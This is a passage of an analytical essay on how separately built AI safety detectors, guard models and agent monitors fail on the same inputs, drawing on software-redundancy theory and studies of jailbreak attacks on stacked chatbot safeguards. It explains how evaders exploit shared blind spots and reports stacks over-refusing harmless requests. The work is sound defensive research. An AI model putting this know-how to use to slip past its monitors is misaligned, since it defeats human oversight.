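Filters that disagree over such borderline cases can still miss the same clearly harmful content. Suppose the two spoiler filters are given 100 clear spoilers and 100 vague hints. Both catch the same 90 clear spoilers and miss the same 10, all about television series. Each also flags 30 hints, with none in common. The filters disagree on 60 of the 200 posts, and their kappa is only 0.375. But their error correlation on clear spoilers is 1, and the second filter catches none that the first one missed.

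The 93% agreement between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 doesn't show how many harmful responses both passed, because the researchers compared the two guards only with each other. Finding those joint misses requires inputs that people have independently judged harmful, including kinds of harm that the filters' own policies leave out.

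## Cases that are hard for every detector

The four guards in Karne's test came from different organisations and had different base models, but they missed many of the same indirectly worded requests. Detectors that share no parts will still tend to miss the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others for every detector. The theory behind this comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program and combining the outputs by vote.

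### How difficulty links separate detectors

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programmers who might write a given program and let $\theta(x)$ be the share whose version would fail on input $x$. Their argument also applies to detectors if $\theta(x)$ is the share of all the detectors people might build that would miss $x$.

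Suppose an organisation picks two of these detectors at random. For a given input, the second detector's chance of a miss doesn't depend on what the first one did, so both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the bad inputs gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two miss rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the average pair of detectors misses more inputs together than the product predicts, even if their developers worked separately.

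In this invented example, half of 1,000 bad inputs are easy and half are hard.

| Bad inputs | Chance of a miss, $\theta$ | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 500 hard | 0.38 | 190 | 72.2 |
| All 1,000 | 0.20 on average | 200 | 72.4 |

Each detector misses 20% of inputs, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 4%. In fact both miss 7.24%, and the extra 3.24 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across inputs, 0.18². The correlation between their errors is about 0.20, even though their misses are independent within each half. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain the intuition in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*: if one version fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. Here, 95% of the inputs the first detector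 misses are hard, so the second detector misses 36% of the inputs the first one missed.

Multiplying the miss rates underestimates shared misses by a larger factor as the number of detectors grows. Three such detectors would all miss 2.7% of the inputs, compared with the predicted 0.8%. Five would all miss 0.4%, about twelve times the predicted 0.032%.

Detectors with low miss rates can still be far from independent, because the dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose every detector always catches the same 99% of bad inputs and has a separate 20% chance of missing each of the rest. Each detector then misses only 0.2% of all bad inputs. But two detectors both miss 0.04%, which is a hundred times the 0.0004% expected if their misses were independent across all bad inputs.

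Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in majority votes. If more than half of the possible programs fail on some input, adding voters also makes the vote more likely to be wrong. At $\theta = 0.6$, one program fails 60% of the time and a vote of three fails about 65% of the time. Detectors avoid this problem if a single flag is enough to block an input. An extra detector can then lower the joint miss rate but not raise it, though it may add false alarms.

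The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. Difficulty also depends on detector design. A passage of AI-written text might be hard for every detector that relies on style and easy for one that checks for a watermark.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its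 output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those cases, so it could never have exposed the Virginia program's mistakes. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any Virginia program.

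About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, several parts of the task required deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer handled only one of the two ways this can happen. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first failed too. However, the same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Each of their programs failed at least 71 times as a result, but this fault made programs fail together on only eight cases.

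Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch most one-off mistakes and leave the common ones behind. Something similar could happen with detectors, since developers can only fix the misses that their tests reveal. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Knight and Leveson's team found that a few types of fault accounted for most of the joint failures.

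The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently, not that they are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of a catastrophic failure due to software design in the safety-critical systems that used several versions, which included Airbus aircraft. But they say there is too little public data to tell how much the multiple versions contributed to this.

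### When methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same pool of developers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. If the two methods have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$,

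$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, so two different detectors can both miss the same input less often than they would if their misses were independent. The next table keeps the first detector from the example above and changes the second, whose overall miss rate stays at 20%.

| Second detector's $\theta$ on the first half | On the second half | Both miss |
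|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 7.24% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.76% |

Popov and his co-authors admit that this outcome may be unlikely for two versions of a program. They think it is more plausible for two ways of finding faults in one program, such as testing it and inspecting its code, because people can choose methods that are good at finding different faults. A monitor's task resembles fault-finding in this respect. Popov and his co-authors also prove that applying one method twice can never do better than if the two attempts failed independently, since whatever the first attempt missed is probably hard for that method.

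This fits Yang's finding that two language-model judges shared far more misses than a judge and a set of text-matching rules did. A judge has to interpret an action, whereas the rules match particular text, so there's little reason for the same actions to be hard for both.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

If monitors are language models, it matters whether different models fail on the same inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

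| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even if they had different developers and architectures. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5 percentage points to this agreement and a shared developer added about 2. On Hugging Face, a shared developer mattered more, adding about 7 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about 1.

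The important figure for two detectors is their joint miss rate, or how often both are wrong, and Kim's percentages don't measure it. But Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others, which is closer to monitoring. These judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models with a version of kappa that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the measure adjusts for accuracy. Model judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's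 answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

Difficulty could explain why better models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, they stop getting easy questions wrong, so a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead nearly every model. Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern, because accurate models will give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

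Shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weak models in the vote can't explain its poor result, because the average model was right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 15 such models with independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

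At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often overruled a correct answer. A set of detectors that blocks an input after a single flag doesn't discard a flag because most of the detectors missed the input.

Some of the hardest questions required a document that the researchers hadn't given the models, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had a misprint in an answer option. In others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". Only some of the hardest questions reflect misconceptions that the models share.

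Forecasts seem to show an even stronger link. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. This isn't comparable with a correlation between detectors' misses, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is

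$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. The two have no misconception in common, but their errors are more correlated than those of the three models. There is better evidence of a shared flaw in the direction of the errors. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

### Two models judging the same claim

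Gorbett and colleagues studied a situation closer to a pair of monitors, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. The failure that matters is false agreement, in which both accept a false claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five collections of claims. They measured each model's verdict by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and separately with a probe that compared the claim's activations in the model's final layer with the averages for true and false claims.

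The joint-miss formula divides false agreement into the amount independent errors would produce and the amount correlation adds. All figures below are percentages of false claims. The text figures come from the adjusted thresholds, which correct for the models' tendency to answer yes.

| Verdicts compared | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | Both accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
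| Text, all pairs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes, all pairs | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Probes, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Probes, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, and nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer errors. Their errors were no more independent than those of the text verdicts, with a correlation of 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the text verdicts involved no extra training.

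Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. Across all pairs, it lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point. The last two rows of the table leave out two families with only one model each, because those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, choosing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, they no longer found a statistically significant benefit. Individual pairs varied far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%.

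The benefit was small partly because the error rates were high. The probes accepted about 21% of false claims. At that rate, lowering the correlation between their errors by 0.07 reduces the share of false claims that both accept by only 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing both error rates from 21% to 18% would lower the share expected from independent errors by the same amount.

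Correlation matters much more for accurate monitors. If two monitors each miss 1% of bad inputs and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same input 0.01% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 this joint miss rate is about 0.37%, and at 0.26 it is about 0.27%. The same change of model family would then prevent more than a quarter of joint misses, so Gorbett's result doesn't show that choosing a different family is pointless.

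Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions, although they didn't test this directly. However, among the claims that both simple probes had accepted, a more accurate type of probe separated the true ones from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The models' activations therefore contained evidence that the simple probes didn't use.

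### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and an organisation that runs monitors often doesn't know. Gorbett and colleagues get around this by testing models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic. This gives a lower bound on false agreement, and there is also an upper bound:

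$$P(\text{both accept both claims}) \le P(\text{both accept the false claim}) \le P(\text{both accept at least one of the same claims})$$

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, each with one true claim and one false one. In 6 pairs, both models accept both claims. In another 70, both accept exactly one claim in common. The rate of false agreement, where both models accept the false claim, must then be between 6% and 76%. If an answer key later shows that the shared claim was false in 4 of those 70 pairs, the rate is 10%. Gorbett's team prove that nobody can narrow the range from the verdicts alone, because swapping which claim is true in a pair wouldn't change any verdict.

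The lower bound works best for models that contradict themselves. On text verdicts at the default threshold, it revealed between 71% and 98% of false agreement, depending on the collection, partly because the models answered yes too often. Adjusting for this changed the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the bound can't reveal its errors. A bound near zero may therefore mean either that two models rarely err together or that they are consistently wrong about the same claims.

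An organisation could use this method on judges by asking in one test whether an action breaks a policy and in another whether it complies. The guarantee depends on exactly one of these being true. If a policy is so vague that an action arguably does both, or neither, two judges could appear to share an error when they don't.

### Ordinary misses and deliberate evasion

The results of these studies show that separately built systems often make errors on the same inputs. Nobody in the studies was trying to evade a detector, so the results only suggest what might happen when someone tries.

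An evader may turn easy inputs into hard ones. In the example with two halves, suppose someone rewrites every easy input so that it is as hard as the others. Each detector then misses 38% of the inputs, and 14.4% get past both, about twice as many as before. The evader doesn't need to tune the change on either detector. But the error correlation falls from 0.20 to zero, because all the inputs are now equally hard. So a low error correlation on altered inputs doesn't mean that few of them get past both detectors.

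The difficulty of the inputs can also be mistaken for transfer. In the original example, the second detector misses 20% of all bad inputs but 36% of those the first one missed, even though no inputs have been altered. If researchers keep only the altered inputs that evade one detector and test them on another, they may see a similar rise even if the alterations had no effect on the second detector. To rule this out, they need to run the second detector on the original versions of those inputs.

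An evasion can also succeed for reasons unrelated to how hard the case is. Nakkiran's images, chosen so that they would not transfer, exploited the flaws of one network and were easy for others of the same design. Two detectors that share many ordinary misses might therefore share few evasions if the evader's changes exploit a quirk of one detector. Researchers could test how closely shared misses and shared evasions are linked by checking, across many pairs of detectors, whether evasions transfer most between the pairs that share the most ordinary misses.

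## What stacked language-model safeguards stop together

Separately built detectors miss many of the same inputs even when nobody is trying to evade them. AI companies still protect their models with several layers of safeguards, and they expect some users to try to get past all of them. How well the layers work in combination depends on how often they fail on the same inputs, which researchers have rarely measured for language models.

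### The argument for defense in depth

The case for stacking safeguards has three steps:

1. Every layer misses some harmful inputs.
2. Different layers miss different inputs.
3. So few harmful inputs get past the whole stack.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* relies on this argument. The company layers its defenses because it thinks no single measure is likely to be enough, and "all of them would need to fail" for a safety incident to occur. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also find the argument in Google DeepMind's plans for preventing misuse and in a post by the researcher Neel Nanda, who treats the study of models' internal workings as one layer among several.

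Dung and Mai accept that no single technique is reliable enough, but they question whether different techniques fail in different circumstances. They compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training could fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways.

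These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They count as a weakness any condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a weakness without failing at the same time. They also leave out monitoring, so their analysis gives a reason to doubt step 2 but doesn't test it for detectors.

Work on detectors has often assumed step 2. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) expects stacked guardrails to work because their mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated". *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), however, says a key unanswered question is whether the layers that protect AI agents fail independently enough.

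### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how failures correlate within a defense stack. Yang later looked for earlier measurements of this and found only theirs. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, a small open chatbot from 2023 that refuses relatively little, and repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, from the same year, which refuses much more.

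Two of the safeguards are filters that check only a prompt's wording, one for improbable text and one for unusual tokens. Two are probes, one at an early layer of the chatbot and one at a middle layer. A guard model checks both prompts and answers. The remaining two change how the chatbot responds. One adds a safety reminder to its instructions, and the other runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. The researchers set the filter and probe thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

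They then ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They ran it three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and a language model graded the answers. The first column of figures below shows the share of those attempts that got a harmful answer from Vicuna. The second column comes from a separate test on 800 prompts, and the last from 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

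| Safeguard | Attempts that produced a harmful answer | Prompts that got the chatbot's own answer, out of 800 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 800 | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 800 | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 793 | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 800 | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 770 | 26% |
| Safety reminder | 75% | 3 | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 0 | 20% |
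| Guard model | 3% | 14 | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The vote helped a little, and the other five had no measurable effect on this attack.

### A correlation that appears without any safeguards

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the attack succeeded on the same requests. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, that would suggest the safeguards share blind spots.

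But the researchers had also attacked the unprotected chatbot three times, and successes in any two of those runs correlated at 0.620 on average. Five pairs of safeguards had higher correlations, by at most 0.026. The three correlations behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so an excess that small could easily be chance. When a person regraded some of the answers without seeing the original verdicts, the average fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

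Two attacks on an unprotected chatbot tend to succeed on the same requests because the chatbot answers some harmful requests more readily than others. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between two safeguards, $A$ and $B$, remains after allowing for this difficulty, $D$:

$$r_{AB\cdot D} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AD}\,r_{BD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AD}^2)(1-r_{BD}^2)}}$$

Suppose two safeguards' results correlate at 0.585 with each other, and each correlates at 0.7 with difficulty. The partial correlation controlling for difficulty is then (0.585 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.19, so difficulty accounts for most of the original correlation.

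Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difficulty of each request by how often the unprotected chatbot gave a harmful answer to it. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. Using a different statistical method, they estimated difficulty's share at 83%. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software, but here the difficulty lies mainly in getting the chatbot to comply rather than in getting past a detector.

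We can learn little from this result about safeguards that work. Five of the six safeguards in these pairs had no measurable effect, so comparing two of those five is almost the same as comparing two attacks on the unprotected chatbot, and we should expect a correlation near 0.62.

The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, largely because the guard failed so rarely. The guard let through 3% of attempts and the improbable-text filter let through 72%. At those rates, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11. The measured correlation was 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard must also have got past the filter.

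### Why evasions seemed to transfer

Those comparisons tested each safeguard on prompts tuned against it, so the safeguards faced the same attack goals but different prompts. To test them on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of attacks, 100 from attacks on the unprotected chatbot and 100 from attacks on each safeguard, and ran them all through every safeguard.

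The high success rates across safeguards are weak evidence that the evasions transferred, because the same 800 prompts produced a harmful answer 73.5% of the time with no safeguard. Leaving out the guard model, prompts produced a harmful answer 71.7% of the time on the safeguard they were tuned against and 69.5% of the time on the others.

Both filters and both probes let at least 770 of the 800 prompts through to the chatbot and returned the chatbot's answer. A prompt that worked on the unprotected chatbot therefore nearly always worked on these four layers too, so the matrix counted one success as several transfers.

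The number of prompts a layer blocks can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but had almost no effect on which prompts produced harmful answers, because the chatbot would have refused nearly all of those 514 anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but more of them would have produced harmful answers. Testing the unprotected model on the same prompts shows both problems.

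### What the assembled stack let through

A company that has tested its layers separately can estimate what the whole stack will let through by counting the requests that every layer failed to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this estimate for several stacks on Vicuna, then attacked each assembled stack.

| Stack | Best single layer | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
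| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety reminder | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Unusual-token filter and vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Together, the six layers without the guard did better than the best single layer, but the improvement was less than half of that predicted. No pair did better than its stronger member. On Llama 2, the six layers together let through 6.3% of attempts, while the predicted rate was 1.3% and the best single layer let through 5.3%.

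Multiplying the layers' separate rates would have given a much worse estimate. For the six layers on Vicuna, it gives about 14%, a quarter of the measured figure. This is mainly because each layer's rate already includes the chatbot's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the predicted and measured figures to interactions between the layers. Chance could also explain much of it. An attack that depends partly on luck will fail on some requests where another try might have succeeded, and the prediction counts a request as safe if even one of the separate attacks failed on it.

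Imagine two safeguards that do nothing. Separate attacks on them would each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, just like two attacks on the unprotected chatbot. By the joint-miss formula, both would succeed on

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

of requests. But a direct attack on the pair would still succeed on 74%. The prediction is therefore 7 percentage points too low even though nothing interacts, and the gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. Estimates from separate tests will tend to be too optimistic whenever an attack's success varies from run to run.

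The full stack, including the guard model, let through 7 of 300 attempts, and the guard model alone let through 9. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers added any protection.

### The guard model under a second attack

The guard's 3% depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests on Vicuna with a second automated attack, and the guard let through 19%. The second attack worked differently and evaluated about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

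The researchers point out that about 81% of the attempts against the guard failed, but most of these would have failed without it, since the second attack succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the unprotected chatbot. The safety reminder, which had made no difference to the first attack, let through only 7%.

A test with one attack can therefore identify the wrong layer as the one worth keeping. The full stack's 2% also may not hold for other attacks, because it depended almost entirely on the guard. The finding about pairs was more stable. Under the second attack, two runs against the unprotected chatbot had an average correlation of 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded that average, by 0.030.

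Combining figures from different publications is riskier still. If one team tested a filter against one attack and another team tested a guard against a different attack, their results don't show how well the filter and guard together would stop either attack.

### What stacking costs harmless users

Any one layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack could stop a request, so each new layer could add false refusals. They tested this with 100 harmless requests that the benchmark pairs with its harmful ones. When they tested the layers separately, at least one layer led to a refusal for 60 of the harmless requests, and the full stack refused 83.

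The stack refused all 60, plus 23 that no layer had caused the chatbot to refuse when tested alone. Chance in the attack can't explain the extra 23, since nobody was attacking. The likely cause is that the safety reminder and the vote both change how the chatbot responds, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the collection of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. The unprotected chatbot had refused about 16% of them.

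For Vicuna under the first attack, the guard model alone was clearly a better choice than the full stack.

| Protection | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The harmless requests in this comparison are unusually close to forbidden topics, so a stack like this would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests. But the comparison shows how quickly refusals of harmless requests can increase when extra layers add little protection.

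Overlap between the layers' refusals should reduce this cost. If layer $i$ refuses a share $f_i$ of harmless requests and the refusals are independent, the stack refuses

$$1 - \prod_i (1-f_i)$$

The independent estimate for the seven layers is 81%, compared with the 60% found by counting. Some of the overlap is the chatbot's own 8%, which is included in every layer's figure. Counting it once lowers the estimate to 68%. With either estimate, assembling the stack more than cancelled the benefit of the overlap.

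Calculating a stack's performance from separate tests may therefore underestimate both the harm it lets through and the harmless requests it refuses. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots, estimates each layer's false-refusal rate from published work and calculates a combined rate of 7.8% if every layer can block independently. The paper calls that rate unacceptable for public services and changes the design so that some layers only raise a risk score, with a target below 3%. Neither figure was measured on the assembled system. OpenAI says it tests components both individually and end to end, and the end-to-end tests can reveal interactions between components that the individual tests cannot.

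A company can avoid many false refusals by not letting every layer block a request on its own. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 1% | 3.96% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 0.04% |

Requiring both flags nearly eliminates false refusals but lets through anything that either detector misses. Under this rule, shared misses lower the system's miss rate instead of raising it. If both detectors missed the same 10% of harmful requests, the system would miss 10%, compared with 19% if their misses were independent.

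Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system of this kind. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe can be sensitive because its false alarms mainly add computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system's predecessor. These rates can't be compared directly with Vicuna's 83%, since most production traffic is unrelated to forbidden topics, but they show that layered protection doesn't have to refuse most harmless requests.

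### What small, older models can't show

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two chatbots from 2023, both tiny by current standards, using one set of harmful requests and single messages rather than conversations. They acknowledge that their percentages are not estimates for current systems. Companies now use stronger models, better classifiers and different kinds of layers. OpenAI's *path to astra*, for example, lists the model's own refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. Offline detection, which the Vicuna stack lacked, can catch misuse after the fact without refusing anyone's request.

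Stronger models are also harder to study. Without safeguards, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of attempts against Llama 2, and the correlations between the attack's three runs were too scattered to serve as a baseline for pairs of safeguards. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but even if those attempts were independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 1%. The stack also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which Llama 2 refused without safeguards.

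Even switching from Vicuna to Llama 2 changed some findings. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation among pairs without the guard on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. On identical prompts, the vote over altered copies reduced harmful answers on Vicuna but not on Llama 2. A layer's value on one model is therefore weak evidence of its value on another, including a newer one.

The weaknesses in the calculations don't depend on the age of the models. If separate tests give the attack too few tries, the evader's luck will make estimates from them too optimistic for any model. Layers that do nothing will appear to share evasions in any test that leaves out the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test a current commercial stack, so the size of these errors for one is unknown.

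## What makes a second monitor add protection

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their full stack of seven safeguards, it let through about as much as its guard model did alone. The number of monitors is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. A second monitor helps if it catches inputs that the first one misses, which depends on how the two differ.

### A second judge or a set of rules

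The most direct evidence comes from Yang's study of monitors for AI agents, which used 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose. A monitor should block 560 of them, allow 379 and only warn about 180. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the monitors, which were four language-model judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the correct label.

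The two judges that each missed 59 dangerous actions (10.5%) missed 29 of the same ones. The second judge therefore missed 49% of what the first had missed, which made it a much weaker backup than its overall accuracy suggested. The rules missed more dangerous actions than either judge, 75 (13.4%), but they missed only 7 (12%) of the 59 that one of these judges had missed. They were about as likely to catch an action this judge had missed as any other dangerous action.

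To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers. If $n$ independent monitors each missed a share $g$ of bad inputs, all of them would miss $g^n$. Yang sets $g$ to the geometric mean of the monitors' actual miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product, and solves for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\ln(g)}$$

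For the two judges, this ratio is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32. For the rules and a judge, it is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06.

| Pair | Miss rates | Geometric mean | Both miss | If independent | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.32 |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 11.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.06 |

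A value of 2 means the pair does as well as two independent monitors. If both monitors have the same miss rate, a value of 1 means the second adds no protection.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. If a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss, every pair of judges was worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules with one judge missed between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. The advantage of combining the rules with a judge is less clear if referrals count as catches, because the four judges then missed 5 and the rules with one judge missed between 2 and 10.

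### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Yang tested whether an organisation should choose a second monitor simply by picking the one with the lowest miss rate. The test added different monitors to each of the four possible sets of three judges. The last column below gives the total number of dangerous actions that the three judges missed and the new monitor caught. It counts an action once for each set it got past, and treats referrals as misses.

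| Added monitor | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Original rules plus rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules for cloud services made the rule set more accurate but added no protection, because the judges had already caught the same actions. A fourth judge was about as accurate as the original rules but caught only a quarter as many actions that the other judges missed. The gap was smaller when referrals counted as catches, with 21 for the fourth judge and 31 for the rules.

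Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had given a general reason to expect such results. They wrote about intrusion detectors, which watch computer systems for attacks, and argued that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. If $P_i$ is the share of attacks that belong to type $i$, and $Q_{A|i}$ and $Q_{B|i}$ are the two detectors' miss rates on that type, then

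$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_i P_i\left(Q_{A|i}\,Q_{B|i} + \mathrm{Cov}_i\right) \le \sum_i P_i \min\left(Q_{A|i},\, Q_{B|i}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ measures how far the same attacks within a type are hard for both. In this invented example, there are two equally common types of attack.

| Monitor | Misses on type 1 | Misses on type 2 | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
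| B | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| C | 28% | 4% | 16% |

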